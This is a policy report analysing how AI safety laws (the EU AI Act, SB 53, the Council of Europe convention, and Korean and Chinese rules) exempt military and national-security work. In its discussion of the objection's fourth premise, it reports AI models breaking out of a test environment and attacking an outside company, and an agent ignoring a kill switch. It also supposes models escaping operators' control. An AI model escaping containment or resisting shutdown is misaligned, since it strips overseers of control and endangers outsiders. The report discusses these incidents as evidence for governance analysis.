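# National-security and government exemptions from AI safety mandates

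## What a national-security exemption is, and the objection to it

A national-security exemption is a provision that frees military, intelligence or related government work from a legal duty that applies to others. Such exemptions are common in AI laws. *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (Cheverton, 2025), a paper sponsored by the company PrimerAI, found that the most wide-ranging and robust civil frameworks leave out military uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that such provisions recur across its sample of twenty jurisdictions.

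Evidence for judging these exemptions is scarce. The mapping study left defence out of its survey, partly because defence agencies often work under unpublished rules, and outsiders cannot tell an unpublished rule from no rule. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise treats military AI as important but sets it aside.

### What a safety mandate would require

A safety mandate is a legal requirement that AI developers take specified safety measures, such as testing a model or reporting accidents. The mandates discussed here apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

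The rest of this report uses one hypothetical example. Suppose researchers have found an alignment technique that works, meaning a method of training or designing an AI system so that it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. Using it takes a developer some months and some computing power, and a legislature wants every frontier developer to use it. What would the statute have to contain?

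The statute would have to settle whom it binds and when its duty begins. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of a Californian law, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 computing operations in training and keeps its heaviest duties for developers with revenues above $500 million. A duty that began only at release to customers would come too late to prevent the damage a misaligned model could do during internal deployment, which is use inside the organisation that built it.

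Existing law is less strict than the measure in the example. California makes large developers write a safety framework, publish it and follow it, but the developers choose the contents. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that goes further. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test for serious risks, report major incidents and submit to regular review by registered outside evaluators, and would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, comes closest to the example. Under it, government bodies would define hazard levels, including loss of control, and set required safeguards for each level, and independent examiners would work inside the companies.

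Both of those are proposals. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes that the United States has no single comprehensive federal AI law. The enacted American rules for frontier developers come from three states, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists as California, New York and Illinois. Those laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, so a law that required developers to use a particular alignment technique would be stricter than any of them.

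### Five forms of exemption

A drafter who wants to spare national-security work from the alignment duty can do it in five ways.

1. **By actor.** The exemption depends on who develops or uses the system. Example: federal AI rules under President Biden, which by the account in Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* essentially exempted the national-security apparatus, including significant parts of the FBI.
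2. **By purpose.** The exemption depends on what the system is for, whoever builds it. Example: the EU AI Act's *Article 2* leaves out AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.
3. **By defining a risk out of the law.** The developer stays bound, but the harm it must guard against does not include certain government conduct. Example: "catastrophic risk" in California's SB 53 excludes risk from lawful activity of the federal government.
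4. **By permission to withhold information.** The developer must do the safety work but may keep parts of the record from readers. Example: SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect national security.
5. **By waiver.** An official gives permission, case by case, to depart from a rule that otherwise applies. Example: in a January 2026 strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that may waive any requirement not set by statute.

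These differences affect how a mandate applies to a company that sells one model to hospitals and to an intelligence agency. The model is a dual-use system, meaning it has both civilian and military or intelligence uses. An exemption by actor covers the company only if the text includes contractors as well as agencies. An exemption by purpose does not cover the shared model if the text says "exclusively", because hospitals use the model too. Suppose the company then adapts the model for defence or intelligence customers and runs this government version on a classified network. If that version counts as a new system with its own purpose, the company may change it, even by training out its alignment, with no duty under the mandate.

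A narrowed definition of risk is less visible. The company is still a regulated developer and still files its documents, but its risk assessment leaves out what the agency might lawfully do with the model. A permission to withhold seems milder still, because the company must use the technique even if it doesn't disclose it. But that depends on whether anyone can find out what was redacted. California requires the developer to describe and justify what it removed, as far as the security concern allows, and to keep the full text for five years.

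A waiver leaves the rule in force and, if someone records it, produces a decision that others can examine later. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told national-security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policy. The memorandum allows waivers of at most one year, which the agency head must report in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days. Hegseth's 2026 memorandum sets no time limit on the Barrier Removal Board's waivers and requires no comparable report.

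Exempt work may still have to follow other rules. In this report, "substitute oversight" means the rules, tests and inspectors that apply to exempt work in place of the mandate. In the United States, much of it applies to national security systems, a legal category of government information systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons or similar functions. Trump's memorandum called for a new policy on AI in those systems within 90 days, as consistent with the civilian rules as is "appropriate". Substitute oversight could in principle be stricter than the mandate, or it could be paperwork that nobody reads. A reader can't tell which from the exemption clause alone.

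### The objection

Critics first attacked these exemptions on civil-liberties grounds. The Just Security piece, from the Biden years, covered facial recognition, social-media monitoring and the scoring of travellers. It argued that security agencies should meet the same baseline as the rest of government, with narrow and public modifications. The objection examined here is about loss of control over very capable systems.

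1. The projects that the law exempts may be the most capable ones.
2. They may also be the ones most driven by rivalry, and so the most tempted to skip safety work.
3. They will not adopt the alignment technique unasked.
4. One unsafe project is enough for catastrophe.
5. So a mandate with the exemption in it misses the risk that matters most.

**Capability.** Comparing exempt and covered projects by training compute, staff and test scores would settle premise 1. Public documents from 2026 are evidence against the premise, at least for models that the US government might build itself. Hegseth complained of models "months or years old" and wanted commercial ones in service within 30 days of public release. Trump's memorandum describes a capability gap between the public and the national-security workforce, with the workforce having the worse tools. These statements are decent but not conclusive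 evidence, because officials with a secret and superior model would have little reason to advertise it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, places the best models inside the leading companies, where undisclosed systems were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026.

That could change even if no government laboratory catches up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that almost no company could carry out the training runs possible by 2030, and proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and firms. If such a partnership counted as national-security work, the leading project would become exempt as soon as the partners signed the agreement.

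**Rivalry.** The Pentagon's language closely fits premise 2. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said "Speed wins; speed dominates" and listed test and evaluation among the barriers he was "blowing up". In his memorandum, he tells staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum never defines "alignment", and the sentence appears in a passage about cycle times and adoption rates, so Hegseth may have meant agreement between offices rather than the alignment of AI systems.

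The premise compares government projects with commercial ones, and commercial developers race too. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that Anthropic's chief executive proposed a controlled slowdown and that the heads of two competitors agreed, which suggests that they don't feel free to slow down alone. A record of which tests each kind of project shortened or dropped under a deadline would be better evidence than public statements.

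**Adoption.** Premise 3 looks like the weakest of the four, because armed forces have their own reasons to want AI that works as intended. Trump's memorandum requires that AI in national-security use be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and tells agencies to prioritize research on those properties. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, however, claims that military AI has no equivalent of the safety reviews and independent testing a new weapon must pass before deployment. That claim is too broad, since the Pentagon has a directive on autonomy in weapons, which Trump told it to update.

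Whether agencies adopt the technique without a legal requirement depends largely on how it affects a model's usefulness and how long it takes. If it makes models more useful, agencies will buy it anyway. If it takes six months and a rival is thought to be three months behind, agencies may skip it even if they generally want controllable systems. Contract terms, test budgets and waiver records would show which they choose. The premise also leaves out the case where an agency adapts a commercial model, which comes with whatever alignment the developer has already trained into it. The question is then whether later changes preserve that alignment.

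The objection assumes that one project is enough to cause a catastrophe. The evidence for this would be incidents, and how far each one spread before people contained it. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tom's Hardware describes another case, in which an OpenAI agent ignored a "kill switch" and staff had to stop it by hand. So one developer's failure can affect outsiders, though it has not yet done so on a catastrophic scale. Baker Botts finds no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths in the incidents the laboratories recently disclosed. The assumption also depends on what "catastrophe" means. California's definition includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and one project could plainly do that. Whether one project could permanently harm a whole civilisation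 depends on how well everyone else, with aligned systems of their own, could fight back.

These incidents, it should be said, came from a commercial developer, the kind of project a mandate is written for.

The word "may" appears in the first two premises but not in the conclusion. Justifying the stronger conclusion requires an estimate of how much of the total risk lies in exempt projects. The phrase "misses the risk that matters most" is also ambiguous. A mandate could make ten commercial laboratories far safer while the largest remaining danger lay in an eleventh project that it did not cover. That would be a reason to narrow the exemption, but the mandate would still have done a great deal of good.

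### Why legislators exempt anyway

Governments usually give four reasons, whose merits are a matter for later.

- **Legal competence:** the body making the law may have no power over defence, as where the EU AI Act's *Recital 24* cites the treaty rule that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state.
- **Secrecy:** tests, reports and registers could show an adversary what a system can do, and Cheverton warns that even a register of the commercial models beneath defence tools could pose a security risk.
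- **Speed against rivals:** a state that waits for safety approval may lose ground to one that does not.
- **Other law:** military AI already falls under rules of its own, above all the international law of armed conflict, which Recital 24 treats as the more appropriate framework.

### Alignment and usage limits

Much of the argument over military AI confuses alignment with usage limits. Alignment means that a system does what its principals intend, the principals being the people or bodies it is supposed to serve. A usage limit means that the system, or the company behind it, refuses certain tasks. Each can exist without the other. A targeting system that does exactly what its commander intends is aligned, and it may have no usage limits. A chatbot that refuses every question about weapons can still depart badly from what its principals intend when it works unsupervised on a long task.

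A government may want alignment but reject limits on how it uses a model, and in 2026 the American government did. Trump's memorandum defines steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives. This is close to alignment, though being able to steer a system does not guarantee that it will pursue those objectives. Hegseth demanded models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications, and ordered "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. OpenAI has still kept some limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the company's statement that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions.

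A defence ministry that complains that a vendor's model refuses lawful orders is objecting to usage limits, which doesn't support an exemption from the alignment technique. The drafter of a statute could therefore exempt the ministry from usage limits and still require the alignment technique.

The distinction is not perfectly clean, however. Developers can train both properties into a model, so removing refusals might disturb the rest of its behaviour, and someone would have to test for that. Shutdown controls are harder to classify. OpenAI has backed a legal requirement for "effective shutdown controls", and a developer's ability to switch off a misbehaving model is an obvious safety measure. But Trump insists in his memorandum that no company be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. To the government, that safeguard is a company veto, so a mandate that requires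 shutdown controls has to specify who can use them.

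## How to read an exemption in Europe, in treaties and in Asia

### Article 2(3), phrase by phrase

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act deals with defence and national security in three sentences, quoted here from *Article 2 Scope*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision as it stood in June 2026. The first preserves the member states' powers over national security. The second, which is the main exemption, excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as anyone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively" for military, defence or national-security ends. This exemption applies to systems "with or without modification" and "regardless of the type of entity" involved. The third exempts systems that never enter the EU market but whose output someone in the EU uses exclusively for those purposes. A European ministry can therefore buy intelligence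 analysis from a system that runs in Virginia without bringing that system under the Act.

Two of the verbs are technical terms. "Placing a system on the market" means supplying it commercially in the EU for the first time. "Putting it into service" means supplying it for first use or starting to use one's own system.

The phrase "where and in so far" means that the exemption covers particular uses of a system rather than the system as a whole. If a hospital and an army run the same software, the Act applies to the hospital's use but not to the army's.

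The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so a developer who sells a system for nine military purposes and one civilian purpose can't claim it for that sale. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, omits the word from its opening sentence, but recitals only help interpret a law and cannot override its articles.

The phrase "with or without modification" lets a ministry retrain a civilian product and keep the exemption. Of the four phrases, this one would do the most damage in an alignment statute. If the legislature in the earlier example copied it, a ministry could buy an aligned model and retrain it to remove the alignment without breaching the statute.

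The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" gives contractors, universities and start-ups the same exemption as a ministry. *Automating Authority*, a study of European police and border agencies by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, points out that a police force using AI for national security is as exempt as an intelligence service, although ordinary policing remains under the Act.

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act adds rules for systems whose purposes are mixed or change over time.

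| What happens to the system | Position under Recital 24 |
|---|---|
| A firm sells it only for military, defence or national-security purposes | Outside the Act |
| A firm sells it for an exempt purpose and a civilian one | Inside the Act, and the provider must comply; armed forces may still use it free of the Act |
| A military system later serves a civilian, humanitarian, police or public-security purpose, even temporarily | Inside the Act; whoever makes the new use must ensure that the system complies |
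| A firm sells it for civilian or police purposes and an army then uses it, modified or not | The army's use is outside the Act |

When a military system moves into civilian use, the burden of compliance falls on the new user rather than the builder. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, ask what guarantees that a police force or prison taking over such a system will comply, and what happens if it doesn't. A police force could perhaps write the missing documentation for a finished system, but it could not go back and meet a duty that applies during training, such as using a required training method. It would have to send the model back to the developer or do without it.

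### Where the wording came from

The exemption in the EU's AI Act widened as the bill was negotiated. The European Commission's proposal, which *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) dates to 21 April 2021, exempted only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, compares that wording with a compromise text from later in 2021, when Slovenia chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate. Slovenia's text added national security to the exemption.

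The present clause emerged in the last stage of the trilogue, the closed talks between the Commission, Parliament and Council, according to Plixavra Vogiatzoglou in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). She traces it to an almost identical clause that member states tried to add to a privacy regulation in 2021. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) also finds that the final text followed the Council's position.

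ECNL had asked whether the earlier drafts exempted a firm that builds a military system without a government order. Such a firm is now covered, because the exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity". The negotiators also dropped the word "developed", so the exemption depends on how people sell, install and use a system rather than on what its builder intended.

Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It applies to civilian and military developers alike. An alignment mandate has to take effect before internal deployment, so copying Article 2(8) might weaken the mandate more than copying the military clause would.

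### Whether the exemption covers models

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI *systems*, but frontier developers make models. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) explains that a model, under the Act, is a trained algorithm without the user interface or hardware that would make it a system. The law firm CMS notes in its guide *General-purpose AI models* that one company may provide the model and another the system, with obligations at both levels. The Act defines providers to include public authorities and agencies as well as companies.

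The Act's heaviest duties on model providers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes any such model has if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. These duties are the closest European law comes to the alignment mandate in the example. Would they bind a company that trained such a model only for defence customers?

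The wording suggests that they would. Paragraphs 6 and 8 of Article 2, on scientific research and on development before release, exclude "AI systems or AI models", whereas paragraph 3, the military exemption, excludes only systems. The early drafts of the two research exemptions, which ECNL reproduces, also covered only systems, and somebody later added models to them but not to the military exemption. That makes it less likely that the difference is an accident, although negotiators did add the rules on general-purpose models part-way through, as Statewatch recounts, when drafts of the military exemption already existed.

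Recital 97 makes it harder for a developer to avoid the duties by delivering a finished defence system instead of a bare model. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that when a developer builds its model into its own system, the model counts as placed on the market once the developer supplies that system or puts it into service.

The opposing arguments start from the sentence in Article 2(3) about member states' powers, which is not limited to systems. A government that commissioned a model for its intelligence service would argue that EU officials asking for the model's test results were interfering with national security. It could add that, under the EU treaties, a member state may withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A ministry that trains a model and keeps it could also argue that it has no duties, because they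 depend on placing a model on the market and it has sold nothing. Recital 97 could defeat that argument if the ministry built the model into a system and put the system into service.

Official guidance has not settled the matter. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a model counts as general-purpose, who counts as placing it on the market, which open-source models are exempt from some duties, and how providers should comply, but they do not cover the defence exemption. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is unlikely to answer the question either, because it sets out measures that providers can take, and the Commission leaves scope to its guidelines. Neither document could settle the question finally, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

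One hint comes from separate guidance, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which has a section on the military and national-security exclusion. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission wants this exclusion and the others read narrowly. A narrow reading would leave defence-only models under the Act. It is the better reading for models that a private company sells to defence ministries, but it is weaker for a model that a government commissions for its own intelligence services. Vogiatzoglou's analysis, the most detailed on the clause, covers only systems, not models.

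A company that sells the same dual-use model to hospitals and armies has placed it on the market, so the company must meet the model duties whatever the armies do with it. This narrows the European exemption in practice, since commercial developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic want civilian customers too.

The position is uncertain again for government versions of a model. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains that, under the Commission's test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing a model's alignment could well affect systemic risk. But a ministry that did this for its own use would argue that it was using a system for an excluded purpose, and the text of Article 2(3) probably supports that argument.

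### La Quadrature du Net and the limits of the treaty argument

In *La Quadrature du Net*, decided on 6 October 2020, the Court of Justice had already limited the argument that national security belongs to the member states alone. The case concerned telecommunications companies that had to store and process customers' data for national security. The court held that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because its purpose is national security. In Vogiatzoglou's summary, the exception covers only what the state does by itself. When the state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law governs, EU rules apply.

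She argues that the AI Act departs from this judgment. Its exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers the private involvement that the court had kept within EU law. She says the case law ranks as primary EU law and overrides the Act, so a future ruling could bring the exemption back into line with the judgment, though she qualifies this claim with "arguably". Statewatch cites her argument and expects the question to reach the court.

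"Contravening", the word Vogiatzoglou uses at the start of her article, may be too strong. The judges were deciding whether member states could escape rules that EU legislators had already imposed on telecommunications companies, not whether legislators may leave private contractors out of a new law. A legislature can generally regulate less than the treaties allow.

Constantino and van der Linden argue more modestly from the same judgment that the treaty did not *require* the EU to exempt AI for national security, and this reply does not refute that argument. Legislators therefore have a respectable legal basis for binding private companies that train frontier models for defence ministries. The argument that the EU lacks competence is much stronger for models that a ministry's own staff build.

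The judgment's definition of national security could also narrow the exemption. The court limited the term to preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could gravely destabilise a country's basic institutions, economy or society. It distinguished these threats from the general and permanent risk of disorder and crime, which is a matter of public security and remains subject to the Act.

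Vogiatzoglou doubts that anyone can apply this distinction when a system goes on sale. Terrorism and cyberattacks can fall on either side, and a developer cannot know how serious or immediate the threats a customer will face will be. A vendor who markets a product as solely for national security is partly predicting how the buyer will use it.

### The critics and the reply from defence procurement

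ECNL wrote its paper during the negotiations, with the support of European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and other groups. Its first objection was that nobody had defined "military purposes". For example, if soldiers on a peacekeeping mission use face recognition that also tries to read emotions, it is unclear whether that is a military purpose or police work done by soldiers. The final text added the word "defence" but left this unclear.

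ECNL also argued that no one can say in advance that a technology serves only national security. Its example was Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. Pegasus was nominally a national-security product, but customers allegedly used it for law enforcement too, and abuses followed on a massive scale. ECNL proposed that any national-security exemption should depend on strict necessity and proportionality, and should leave other EU law in force. This would have replaced a blanket exemption with something closer to a case-by-case test.

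A third argument in the paper bears more directly on safety. ECNL points out that most of the Act's requirements are basic: a system should be accurate, robust and secure, and work as specified. Removing them from defence and intelligence risks putting unreliable systems where mistakes do the most harm. This argument supports an alignment duty better than it supports the Act's bans on particular practices, because an intelligence service that has reasons to want a forbidden surveillance tool would still want the tool to work properly.

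Statewatch quotes journalists who warned that police could invoke national security to monitor climate protests with AI. It adds that this may be more complicated in practice, given the court's case law.

In 2024 Vogiatzoglou questioned whether developers will use the exemption much. Security agencies often lack the money and staff to build their own systems, so they depend on industry. A company that sells to both police and intelligence services would have to maintain both a compliant version and an exempt one, and a product for national security alone may not be profitable. She suggests that the clause may be more of a power play than a working rule. Her doubt seems plausible for training a separate frontier model, which is very expensive, but less so for a government version of an existing model, because the developer has already paid for the underlying model and adapting it costs far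 less.

Defenders of the exemption reply that military AI is already subject to rules. In *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify describes procurement, certification and operational standards for defence systems as "de facto mandatory". Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX is not persuaded, because systems that keep changing would need continuous monitoring to stay compliant with civilian rules.

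Constantino and van der Linden give an example that supports Gambula's side. A 2017 law requires the Dutch intelligence services to use accurate and complete data and trustworthy algorithmic models, requirements that may be much the same as the Act's own. However, they doubt that every member state has such a law or a service with a clean record. Existing rules can replace a mandate only if they address the same danger. A certificate showing that a system meets its specification does not necessarily show that the system will pursue its operators' goals in situations the specification does not cover.

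### Two projects from the European Defence Fund

Besliu also describes two projects that illustrate the problem of civilian reuse. Both receive money from the European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for defence research and development.

FaRADAI is an €18 million project to develop AI that can adapt in military settings where data is scarce. Several companies take part, including the German firm HENSOLDT, whose mission computers can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft. HENSOLDT says the computers are in operational use but that neither they nor the sensors have gone into civilian service. It declined to answer questions about FaRADAI and referred them to the project's coordinator and the EU authority.

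EU-GUARDIAN is a €13.5 million project that automates the handling of cyber incidents across military networks. The Spanish company Indra leads it and also sells IndraMind, a product for automating critical defence operations and modernising civil infrastructure.

The article documents that firms working on exempt projects also sell, or could sell, to civilian customers, and that neither has explained what keeps data, tools and know-how from passing between its military and civilian work. It offers no evidence that either funded system has moved into civilian use. EU-GUARDIAN looks like the easier of the two to adapt, because defending a military network is similar to defending a railway's. If Indra adapted the system for a railway, Recital 24 would bring that version under the Act. Recital 24 has much less effect on know-how, since engineers can apply what they learned on a military project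 to a new civilian product without transferring any system.

Nobody at EU level follows these systems after their funding ends. According to Besliu, the Commission said that the fund is a research and development instrument and "does not go further than that". Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi argues that checking a system only when it enters the civilian market is too late, because by then regulators cannot fully examine how developers collected the data and trained the models. Neither project is known to involve a frontier model, but his argument would apply more strongly to one, because its developers would make the choices during training that determine its alignment.

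### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The convention is the only binding international treaty on AI, according to the survey *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

Article 3 of the convention exempts national defence more broadly than national security. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national-security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human-rights law, and the state's own democratic institutions. Matters of national defence fall outside the convention with no such condition.

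The national-security wording became looser during the negotiations. Constantino and van der Linden report that a December 2023 draft limited the exemption to "essential" national-security interests. The final text drops that word. They had expected argument about what "essential" meant, but a court could have tested a claimed exemption against even a vague limit.

Still, unlike the AI Act's clause, the treaty's exemption includes in the same sentence a condition that a state relying on it remains bound by its other obligations under international law. Vogiatzoglou points out that the treaty's explanatory report lists examples of these obligations, including those under the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exemption for national security. A drafter could use the same structure in an alignment statute by exempting a purpose only if named safety duties still apply.

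The convention would do little against a misaligned frontier model even without Article 3. The mapping study found no provision in it on loss of control, and concluded that negotiating or signing it gave no jurisdiction in the study's sample a duty directed at general-purpose AI.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act of 2025 exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, to the extent that a presidential decree specifies. Unlike the European clause, the exemption refers to AI in general, so the argument about systems and models doesn't arise. If "developed and used" requires both, a commercial model that the army buys does not qualify, because its developer also made it for other customers, whereas the European clause would exempt the army's use of it.

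The reference to a decree lets the government list exempt systems precisely and in public, which helps anyone checking whether a claim is genuine. But it also lets the government lengthen the list without going back to parliament.

South Korea deserves attention because the mapping study found that only it and the EU have a binding, economy-wide law in force that requires providers of general-purpose AI to assess systemic risk. Across the study's twenty jurisdictions, only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU imposed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

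Military exemptions recur across that sample, which covers only civilian rules. Most of these countries, however, have few binding duties from which to exempt a defence laboratory. The exemptions will matter more once their legislatures pass binding mandates. Several bills that would impose duties on providers are pending, including ones in Kenya, Chile and Brazil. None of the twenty countries currently hosts a frontier developer.

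China does host frontier developers, and its rules on generative AI have a similar effect by different means. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued in 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. The measures contain no military exemption and hardly need one, because a model trained for the armed forces is not a public service.

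The same limit also exempts a commercial laboratory's most advanced model as long as the laboratory keeps it in-house. Comparing countries by searching their laws for the word "defence" would therefore miss China's exemption, even though it covers both military projects and internal deployment.

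## How to read an exemption in United States law

### What California's definitions leave out

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, has no clause on the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Most government work is still exempt because it falls outside the law's definitions, much as it does under China's rules.

The most important definition is "catastrophic risk", because a large developer's main duties are to assess, manage and report on this risk. In AGORA's copy of the statute, it means a foreseeable risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder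 or theft without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government".

The exclusion for lawful federal activity can be read broadly or narrowly. Suppose the Air Force lawfully runs a frontier model in an exercise and the model escapes its operators' control. On a broad reading, the developer never had to assess that risk, because it came from a lawful federal activity. On a narrow reading, the exclusion covers only harm that the government lawfully chooses to cause, such as an authorised cyberattack on an enemy's power grid, so the developer did have to assess the risk of an escape.

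The narrow reading seems better. The legislature instructed courts to construe the act liberally in favour of its purposes, and it named loss of control as a danger in its findings. A developer's lawyers would answer that "from" refers to the source of a risk, which here was the exercise. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, so a court may never have to choose between the two readings.

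On either reading, the exclusion covers only lawful activity by the federal government. A company's assessment should therefore include the possibility that an agency exceeds its powers. The exclusion does not apply to work for the California police or the British Ministry of Defence. It also covers only the government's own activity, while the main definition concerns the developer's conduct. If the Pentagon pays for a training run and the model escapes from the company's own servers during it, the company will struggle to argue that the escape was federal activity.

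The exclusion was added late in the bill's development. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opposition. The same round of amendments dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The analysis contains no separate security rationale for the exclusion.

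SB 53's definition of "frontier developer" probably also excludes government laboratories. It covers a "person" who trains a frontier model, and the law does not define "person". American courts generally presume that the word does not include the government, as the US Supreme Court did in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000). California's Supreme Court similarly held in *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006) that public school districts were not "persons" under the state's false claims law. Other evidence of what a legislature meant can override the presumption, but a federal agency would have the stronger argument.

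Even if an agency counted as a person, the heavier duties would not apply to it, because it is funded by congressional appropriations rather than by revenues that could reach the $500 million threshold. The revenue test, which also counts affiliates' revenues, exempts some private projects from those duties too. A new company that trains a very large model with investors' money and has few customers would have only the lighter duties, chiefly a basic report on each model and reports of serious incidents. The statute imposes civil penalties only on large developers, so the new company could not be fined under it for ignoring even the lighter duties.

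### What still binds a company that supplies the government

The definitions that exempt the agency exempt its supplier from much less. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and a federal agency is a third party. A large developer that delivers a new frontier model to the Pentagon must therefore publish a transparency report by the time of delivery. The report must include the model's intended uses, a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

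A substantially modified version of an existing model needs its own report, a requirement that would cover many government versions. But developers decide which modifications are substantial, and describe how they decide in their safety frameworks. A company could set a high threshold, and the statute provides no standard for correcting it.

The definition of "deploy" also excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This makes sense for outside testing, since a developer should be able to give examiners a model before writing the final report. It makes less sense for a long joint project, because a company could spend a year adapting a model with an agency's engineers on a classified network and still argue that it had not deployed anything.

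The rules for internal deployment matter more for loss of control. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must send a summary of any assessment of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law. A company that trains a model for an intelligence agency and first runs it in-house must give the state the same assessment as it would for a commercial product.

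The permission to redact for national security applies only to documents that a developer publishes, and the developer must explain each redaction and keep the originals. The permission does not excuse the developer from publishing, so a company with a model whose existence is secret would need another provision to justify publishing nothing.

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report. Two of them depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, so the exclusion for federal activity applies only to those two. They are harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model that materially increases such a risk. The other two are a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that has the same result. If the Air Force's escaped model injures one airman, the developer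 must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, even though the developer may never have had to assess the risk.

Retraining by someone other than the original developer can fall outside the law. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. A defence contractor that buys access to a finished model and retrains it with a small fraction of that amount probably does not qualify, and an agency that retrains the model itself is probably not a "person". The original developer remains responsible for the model it delivered, but nobody has to assess the version the agency uses. In the running example, a customer could therefore remove a model's alignment without breaking the law.

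### The federal-contract clause

SB 53 ends with several general provisions that are not part of any code, so a reader who reads only the chapter on frontier developers in the Business and Professions Code can miss them. One suspends the act, but only "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body.

The words "strictly" and "to the extent" keep the clause fairly narrow. A contract that allows an agency any lawful use of a model does not conflict with the developer's duty to publish a framework, because the developer can do both. But if a contract forbids the developer to tell anyone without a security clearance about an incident, it conflicts with the duty to report that incident, and only that duty lapses. The clause also applies to the whistleblower protections, so an employee whose company had signed such a contract might lose the right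 to go to the state's Attorney General, but would probably keep the right to go to a federal authority.

In other respects the clause is broad. It covers contracts with any federal body, including the Department of Agriculture as well as the National Security Agency (NSA). The contract need not be classified or predate the law, and the company does not have to notify the state that it is relying on the clause. An agency and its supplier can in effect write their own exemption into a contract that the public may never see.

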